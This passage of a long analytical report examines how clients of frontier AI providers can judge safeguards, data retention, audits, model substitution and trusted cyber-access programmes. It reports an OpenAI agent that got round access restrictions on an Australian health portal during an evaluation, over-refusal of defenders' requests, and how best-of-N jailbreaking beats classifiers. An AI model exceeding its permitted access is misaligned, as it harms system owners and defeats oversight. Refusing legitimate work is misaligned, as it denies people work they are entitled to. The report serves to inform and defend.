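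Researchers and developers objected within hours. Some mainly disliked the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress, and gave the hypothetical example of a cancer researcher who would get worse help as soon as the work involved AI.

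Anthropic reversed the decision about a day after the release. It apologised, telling Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API clients would be given a reason. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought dropping the whole category would be much better.

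Anthropic had a safety reason for the safeguard but also a commercial interest in holding back rivals, and a client could not tell from outside how much each counted. The quick reversal suggests that public criticism can protect clients where contracts do not. But critics knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic disclosed it. If a provider did not disclose a similar safeguard, its clients might not find out for a long time.

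### Thirty days of stored data

Before Fable 5, many banks, law firms and other regulated clients used Claude under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store requests or answers after processing them. Even then, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers and could store content where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It began to require all traffic to be stored for 30 days for Fable 5 and models of similar capability. It promised not to train models on the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

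The requirement also covers clients that reach the model through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's equivalent platform, the cloud company keeps the retained data and is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. On Microsoft's platform, Anthropic is the processor. How the software company buys access to the model may therefore determine which company stores the messages of the hospital's patients.

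Stored records help because some attacks are hard to detect from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the classifier. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 95 per cent. A filter that keeps no records treats the 300th attempt like the first, but anyone who can see the previous 299 will recognise the attack. By the same arithmetic, an honest client who sends many requests is more likely to have a task interrupted.

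A thief using a bank's stolen password or access key may send requests that each look ordinary, so that only a change from the bank's usual traffic reveals the theft. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

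Suppliers therefore have good reason to keep records, but the reason for keeping them for 30 days is less clear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing why this should be 30 days. An attacker could spread an operation over two months. A longer period would catch more such attackers but expose more confidential data, and Anthropic has not published figures that would let clients judge this trade-off.

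A company that lets Anthropic store its data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Many firms also restrict who may read certain records, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among the people allowed. A hospital that had promised patients that no outside company would keep their messages would have to renegotiate that promise or stay with another model. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the latest Opus model had no data retention requirement, so in effect these clients had to choose between confidentiality and Anthropic's strongest public model.

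Competition seems to have helped clients. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes an Anthropic report in which the company predicted that the policy would be unpopular and a risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, instead offering zero retention to eligible clients of its most advanced models. It is also testing a method that would hide requests and answers from OpenAI even during processing. Less than a month after OpenAI announced its zero-retention offer in August, Anthropic announced an alternative that keeps the 30-day retention period but changes who holds the data. Such competition could also push providers to drop worthwhile safeguards.

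### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta to eligible clients on 23 November. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 clients helped design it, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A company that supplies a hospital's software probably had no say in the design, though it may benefit from what the banks obtained.

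Under EFS, the live classifiers still check every request, but the system then writes encrypted records to storage in the client's own cloud account. The client holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and pays for the storage. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS itself. According to Metz, the cloud company occasionally runs Anthropic software that scans the stored records for 15 minutes at a time.

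If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The alert includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*), but not the requests or answers themselves. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot read the conversations. The client's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

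The investigation may be difficult. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the product's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the client's own staff cannot read directly. If the hospital's security team received an alert about three transcripts, it might need its own separate logs to find out what they contained. A client that kept no such logs, perhaps for the same confidentiality reasons that led it to choose EFS, could have trouble judging whether the alert was correct.

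On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests sent through the main messages interface, but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic-hosted agents. It does not yet work on Microsoft's platform. In the meantime, some eligible clients can use Fable with zero retention for internal applications, but Anthropic describes this as temporary and may change or withdraw it.

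EFS gives clients control over the data and the investigation, but Anthropic still decides what counts as suspicious, and has not said how long a period its software examines at once. Clients also take on work that Anthropic's reviewers used to do. A large bank already has a security team to handle alerts, but a small software company may have nobody on duty outside working hours, and an alert about a stolen key is much less useful if nobody reads it for days.

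EFS works best when the client is the victim of the misuse, as with a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions. If the client's own staff are the attackers, their colleagues, or even the attackers themselves, may do the first human review. Anthropic also receives a copy of the alert and can cut off service, which reduces this risk, but it would have to act without having seen the conversation.

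### Central safeguards and local judgement

A supplier that serves thousands of clients can see patterns across them that no single client can see. If an attacker sends 20 requests through a stolen account at each of 50 clients, each client sees 20 unusual requests, while the supplier sees all 1,000. EFS may weaken this advantage somewhat, because Anthropic receives only metadata from clients that use EFS. Anthropic could still learn from the metadata that many clients had the same kind of alert in the same week, but not that the attackers used the same words.

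A supplier can also test its safeguards far more thoroughly than its clients can. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met a goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. The goal covered only classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged its own success. Even so, no hospital could do comparable testing, and some providers' standard terms would forbid it to try.

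A supplier can also correct a fault for all its clients at once. When Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks in August, clients did not each have to retune a filter. But the original fault had also affected all of them. For about two months, a biology company with a harmless question had to accept an answer from Opus 4.8, hope for a place in a small programme for vetted researchers, or go to another provider. A change that let dangerous requests through would also affect every client. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Clients can count the wrongful blocks in their own work, but not the attacks that the classifiers miss.

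The main weakness of a central safeguard is that the supplier knows little about who is asking. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of malicious questions about drug toxicity and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. If one in 1,000 such questions from the general public is malicious, a million questions produce about 950 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, which may be acceptable. Among a hospital's own pharmacists, perhaps one question in a million is malicious. Over a million of their questions, the same classifier would still flag about 10,000 innocent ones and catch at most one malicious one. The hospital knows who is asking and would sensibly set a higher threshold for flagging.

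The supplier cannot just take the hospital's word that its users are pharmacists. Someone who steals a pharmacist's password also gets the pharmacist's threshold, and a client that wanted to do harm would also describe its staff as pharmacists. The client also has too little reason to pay for prevention, because if a model helps somebody make a virus, nearly all the victims will have no connection to the client. The supplier's judgement should probably prevail for dangers of this kind, even if some pharmacists get a weaker model's answers.

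The argument is much weaker for ordinary medical questions, where the people at risk are the hospital's own patients and the hospital is responsible for them. Wrongly blocking an answer about a blood thinner can also harm a patient, and the hospital can weigh that harm against the risk of answering better than Anthropic can. A provider could verify the hospital once and let it set thresholds for such questions within limits, while keeping the weapons classifiers fixed. On Fable's standard service, the hospital can choose only what happens after a flag, so its best option is to record every fallback notice and use the records to argue for an exception.

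## What a client can find out about the model it uses

A fallback notice shows the hospital only that another model in Anthropic's service answered. The hospital needs to know much more to judge whether the chatbot is safe for patients on blood thinners, and how much it can learn depends on its access. The table lists the kinds of access from shallowest to deepest.

| Access | What a client can check | What suppliers offer |
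|---|---|---|
| System card | Which tests the provider ran and which faults it admits | Public for most leading models, in varying detail |
| Test queries | How the service answers the client's own questions | Open to API clients, within the contract's limits on testing |
| Logs | What users asked, what they received and when the answers changed | Clients can record their own traffic; suppliers keep most internal records |
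| Reasoning summary | Roughly how the model reached an answer | Common on hosted models |
| Full reasoning | Which facts the model considered on the way | Mainly open-weight models |
| Activations and weights | What the model represents internally, and how it holds up under the strongest attacks | Mainly open-weight models |

System cards sometimes contain facts that no client could discover by testing. For example, clients learned of Fable 5's hidden safeguard from a system card. Logging is the easiest improvement for the hospital to make itself. If the software company records each question, the leaflets sent with it, the answer and the model's version, the hospital can later work out when the answers about ibuprofen changed. The hospital still won't see the scores Anthropic's classifiers gave each question.

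Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the chatbot tells the patient to ask a pharmacist, the full reasoning might show whether the model took her blood thinner into account or overlooked it and was only following a general instruction to be careful. A summary could easily leave this out. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) treats the summary as the only part of the reasoning that an outside auditor of a hosted model can use. Suppliers probably withhold the rest partly because a rival could train its own model on it. Even the full reasoning is imperfect evidence, because models' explanations often do not match how they reached their decisions.

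A client that runs an open-weight model can see everything in the last three rows. It may still know nothing about the training data, and a hospital is unlikely to employ anyone who can interpret activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a request.

### What the suppliers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

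The fall of nearly a third in the average score is hard to interpret because the index changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the new edition raises the standard for several indicators and adds four companies, including the two lowest scorers. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, OpenAI 14 and Mistral 37. Some of the decline in disclosure is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Still, the index is better evidence that disclosure is poor than that it has fallen by that much.

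Developers publish many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 developers adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. A model might therefore do well on a medical exam because it has already seen the questions, and a hospital using it could not tell.

The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which suggests that clients can get more information from a supplier that depends on them. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Unless the law requires more documentation, a hospital that wants one of the strongest models will probably have to accept a provider that scored in the middle group.

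### Why queries alone fall short

Independent auditors could in principle supply the missing information, but they have usually only been able to query the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs and will naturally choose those that seem relevant, so they can miss a failure triggered by an odd phrase. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without removing the underlying flaw.

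Querying a chatbot doesn't show whether a refusal comes from the model or from the filters around it. An auditor who sees the chatbot refuse to state a lethal dose cannot tell whether it would still refuse if the supplier loosened a filter.

An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use this to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a few examples, to see whether dangerous abilities return that earlier training had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Queries can reveal cases of pandering, but failing to find any is weak evidence that there are none. Showing that the model's internal state contains no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger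 evidence. Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which helps an auditor decide where to look.

Developers worry that auditors might leak their models. The paper suggests that auditors could run their tests through a controlled interface, without copying the weights, or work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. The hospital's contracts give it almost no right to either kind of access.

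*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the strengths of queries, which work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show how the system would really behave. The two papers are compatible, since the second treats query access as a minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Queries also let the hospital test the model together with the filters and leaflets that patients will encounter. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are still immature. But an auditor with deep access could look once for dangers that thousands of clients would otherwise each miss.

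Some auditors cannot get even minimal access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, report that Amnesty International could not complete its audit of a public-sector algorithm in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access. Over ten years, they found fewer than twenty published independent evaluations of AI systems in use anywhere in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, or South and Southeast Asia. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits, so it has an interest in demand for them. Eticas completed an audit of a system that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risk, but the report was never published, so other governments considering similar systems could not learn from it.

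### How many clean answers are enough

The hospital can at least test the chatbot itself. If each answer has a chance *p* of being dangerous, the chance that clinicians check *n* independent questions and find no dangerous answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they find none, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

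If the hospital tests 300 answers and finds none dangerous, it can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If patients ask 50,000 questions a year, that still allows for up to 500 dangerous answers. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 1,000 hours of clinicians' time at two minutes each. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Software could do the checking, but if it missed a fifth of the dangerous answers, the hospital would need 37,500 trials with no failures detected instead of 30,000.

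Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything without further assumptions. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system stays the same and that the test questions are a random sample of those patients will ask. Asking 300 questions a hundred times each gives 30,000 answers, but if failures depend mostly on the question, those answers are little more informative than 300 trials. The rule also doesn't cover attackers, because they pick the worst question rather than a random one.

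A model update breaks the first assumption. The hospital then has 30,000 trials of the old version and none of the new one, and can rely on the old results only if it believes that the two versions behave alike. A quick recheck could easily miss a rise in failures. If the update raised the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would have only a 26 per cent chance of finding a single failure by checking 300 answers from the new version.

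A change in use breaks the second assumption. Suppose 2 per cent of the original 30,000 questions, or 600, concerned blood thinners. The hospital then offers the chatbot to its heart patients, and blood thinners now account for half of all questions. With only 600 relevant trials, the failure rate on blood thinners could be as high as 0.5 per cent, so the same clean record can only rule out an overall failure rate above about 1 in 400, instead of 1 in 10,000. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three audits in India that found a similar problem with commercial face and speech recognition. Services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices.

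### Whether the service runs the stated model

These results are also useful only if the service runs the model the hospital tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls it model substitution when a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A provider might do this just to save money.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to check whether a service runs the same model as a reference copy. It uses a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The tester sends about 25 prompts, roughly ten times each, to both the service and the reference copy. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies give varying answers. The test therefore measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which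 two answers to the same prompt have the same word fragment or character. If the models are the same, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set. The test statistic is the average similarity within the first set, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. To check whether a high value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the statistic each time.

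In simulations, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real alteration, was 77.4 per cent. The alterations included quantization, which saves computing costs by storing a model's parameters less precisely. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints (points of access) through which nine companies offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

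That result is now historical, and it does not show that the 11 endpoints were worse. The size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding test. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed them all. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The method runs each returned answer through a separate copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable its words are. Legitimate differences in settings tend to raise or lower this measure across a whole batch of answers, so the method corrects for the shift before counting the answers that still look very unusual. With 200 requests and one in ten going to a substitute, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting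 the substitution in 13 of 16 test conditions. When the provider made no substitutions, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. An adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues detected nothing at this rate of substitution.

The method failed when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, on its developer's own platform, and the answers were long. Even when a quarter of requests went to that substitute, the chance of detection was at most 7 per cent. The company behind the paper, TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted the competing tests itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

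*API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, so it does not work for Claude or OpenAI's closed models. Other methods compare a service with a trusted endpoint. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks trivial everyday questions and uses the distribution of one-word answers as a fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies fingerprinting to relays, which forward requests to somebody else's model, and covers 16 models, including some from the Claude and GPT families. These methods can show that a reseller's service differs from the official one, but the client has to trust the official one.

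The most serious evidence of model substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three services that resold access without documenting where it came from. Eleven failed a fingerprint check. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. These results give the hospital a reason to ask where its software company buys access, but no reason to distrust a major cloud company, because the study excluded documented channels such as Azure. A reseller that passed one check could still change models the next day, or recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

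A client that buys from an official provider is more likely to face changes at an endpoint that the provider still regards as serving the same model than to face substitution. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the two problems. The two-sample test can also help detect these changes, with the service's own earlier answers as the reference. The hospital could save a few hundred answers on the day its clinicians approve the chatbot and compare new ones with them each month. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the chatbot had got worse.

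The software company would have to help with this test, because the application's own instructions affect the answers. If the hospital tested only through the chat window, it could easily mistake a new instruction for a new model. In the study by Mei and colleagues, audits flagged one endpoint that openly added its own instructions 79 per cent of the time with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones.

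### Faults between the parts

The combined system can fail even if every supplier delivers what it promised. Suppose the safety filter removes doses from the hospital's leaflets because someone planning an overdose might want them. The model receives a leaflet with the dose missing and supplies one from memory that is wrong for this patient. The filter passes its maker's tests because it removes doses reliably, and the model passes its provider's tests because it answers accurately when given complete leaflets. Neither company would find the fault, since it appears only when the filter and the model are used together.

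*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls such chains of interaction "cascades". In its example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the case a crisis, and her passing stress leads to a formal report. The example is hypothetical, and the paper does not measure how often such failures happen. But it argues convincingly that they are hard to find because each organisation usually sees only the parts it manages. An open-weight model would not solve this, since the software around it can still be closed.

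A test of the whole chatbot could reveal the wrong dose but not its cause. To find the cause, the hospital would need records of what each part received and passed on, and those records may be spread across three companies. Because a change to any part can create a new fault, the hospital should repeat at least a short test of the whole chatbot after every change, but it can do so only if its suppliers announce their changes.

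### Hearing about an incident

Some faults never appear in a client's tests or logs, so the client has to rely on the supplier to report them. The best-documented recent case involves an organisation that was not a client. In June 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent got round access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

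According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents tabled in November, gives the first two dates in Australian time, which makes them a day later. OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws, where staff saw it on 11 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, four days later.

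OpenAI learned of the breach 54 days after it happened and notified the agency 30 days later. It attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. The agency could then have begun its own search a month earlier. The agency's own monitoring had also missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the government's investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

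Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI for this work and no reason to expect OpenAI to contact it. A hospital that buys from OpenAI is in a better position because OpenAI at least knows whom to contact. If the hospital can negotiate, it should ask for a notice period that starts when the supplier first suspects a problem rather than when the supplier finishes investigating. It should also give the supplier a contact address that someone checks every day.

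## Who receives the strongest models and expert help

A hospital that finds the weak points in its software before attackers do will have fewer incidents. Suppliers are wary of selling the models best at finding these flaws, because such models can often write programs to exploit them too. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore sell heavily safeguarded versions to everyone and offer versions with fewer safeguards to organisations they have vetted, an arrangement called trusted access. Suppliers also give some clients extra help, from free usage to expert engineers who work on site.

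### From application to removal

Anthropic at first chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. In April 2026 it gave the model to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the tasks the company expected them to do, including searching their own code for flaws and attacking systems with the owners' permission (penetration testing). Mythos 5 later succeeded the preview model. In October, Anthropic replaced its two trusted-access schemes with a single programme that takes applications (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

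OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, was broader from early on. According to TestingCatalog, it was already expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April. The table is based on Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and OpenAI's Daybreak help page, updated in November.

| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | What stays restricted |
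|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Most attack techniques |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also penetration tests and simulated attacks | Ransomware, tests of high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Also tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Very little |
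| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Defensive work similar to Defense Access | Cyber models; the newest general models mostly keep standard safeguards |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Also advanced security tests and research | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak may have to describe their security work and prove their identity. OpenAI considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion probably favours a company whose software runs in many hospitals over any single hospital. Spending more does not guarantee admission. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while a Red Team review may take weeks. If a foreign central bank applied for Specialized Access to test its payment network, US officials would take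 part in the review.

After OpenAI approves a client, an administrator must still choose which employees or projects get access, and the access must be enabled for each request. Clients may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. They may not resell the access or build it into anything their customers use, so the hospital's security team could use Daybreak, but the hospital could not build it into its recovery chatbot.

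Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic's programme requires data retention, though the company said in October that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would let eligible clients keep the records themselves. GPT-6 Cyber works only from approved internet addresses, and requests involving high-risk behaviour trigger more frequent check-ins with OpenAI.

A client that breaks the rules can lose its account under the ordinary suspension clauses, but clients can also lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI gave individual members until 1 October to set up a physical security key, and will remove an older cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its API in February 2027.

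### How much each tier unlocks

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Without trusted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate with no safeguards as 67.6 per cent, so Red Team Access removed essentially all of the safeguards' effect in this test.

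*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar gap on a different test, which measures how often a model answers advanced requests such as how to combine several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5 per cent of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Daybreak Red, answered 95.0 per cent.

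The lower tiers are meant for defence, so these low scores are partly intended. But defenders sometimes need attack techniques. If the hospital's security team finds two minor flaws and wants to prove that together they expose patients' records, it will probably need the higher tier. The hospital may struggle to qualify if it has never employed anyone to do that kind of testing.

OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it classes as having critical cyber capability. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Daybreak customers got it on 3 September, before a broader release to paying users. Ordinary clients get Astra with standard safeguards, which in most cases OpenAI relaxes only for clients approved for Daybreak Red. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited group of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI says this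 model beats Astra on most cyber tasks.

### Who was admitted

Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which already dominate cloud computing and chips, and one bank, JPMorganChase. In June Anthropic began adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

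Choosing partners by their reach makes sense. If one company's records system runs in 2,000 hospitals, a single fix protects every hospital that installs it. But the same criterion would exclude almost any individual hospital. If a local contractor wrote a hospital's booking system, no partner is likely to inspect it.

Anthropic has not published the expanded list. SecurityWeek cites a *Financial Times* report that the list includes Okta, Samsung, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and NATO. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of Indian organisations also joined, without naming them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that governments and financial institutions are reviewing the risks Mythos poses to them. Without a list of applicants, outsiders cannot tell how many banks or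 regulators asked for access and did not get it.

A government decision made some vetted partners wait to regain access to Mythos 5. After the US export-control order of June 2026, Anthropic restored the model first to selected American organisations, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had to coordinate with the US government before restoring access for the other partners, including the foreign ones.

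### What defenders found and fixed

In the first weeks of Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's own scan covered over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It flagged 6,202 possible flaws that Mythos Preview rated severe. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were severe.

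Repairs came much more slowly. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported about 530 severe flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Many reports were recent and some fixes go unannounced, so the eventual share will be higher. But several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

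By October the totals were much larger. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans another 5,500. More than 33,000 of them were severe. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, about 7 per cent of the flaws. That percentage is rough, because one patch can fix several flaws and the data come from only 33 organisations, which did not all classify their findings the same way. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

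OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. News reports disagree about the repairs. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all the flaws. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, citing Channel NewsAsia, says Mozilla had begun issuing fixes and Linux developers had received 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. The second account seems more plausible because someone has to check a proposed fix before adopting it.

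The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic replied that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. But it has relaxed its confidentiality terms so partners can publish what they find, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. When it launched a wider security initiative in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

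### For and against restriction

Anthropic argued in May that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. Restricting access therefore gave defenders a head start. Willison, who later criticised the hidden safeguard on Fable 5, supported the restriction at launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

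A head start is useful only if defenders repair their software before it ends. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If repairs continue to lag this far behind discoveries, many known flaws will still be unrepaired when attackers get similar models. Still, an immediate public release would have given attackers the model before defenders had made even the first repairs.

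The main objection to restricting access is that excluded organisations face the same attackers without the same tools. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After its expansion that month, Glasswing covered about 200 organisations, at most about 0.2 per cent of that number. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were frequently refusing many defenders' requests. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

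Excluded organisations lose more when the restricted models are further ahead of other models. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, restricting it does little harm to excluded defenders but also prevents little misuse. Anthropic cites contrary evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

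Suppliers can reduce this conflict by sharing a model's findings without giving access to the model. Since August, clients on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos 5 scan code they own and suggest repairs. They see the results but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the scanning service carries much less risk than direct access. It seems to work well for clients that write their own software. It helps the hospital less, because hospitals buy most of their software from companies that keep the code private.

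### Engineers, credits and intermediaries

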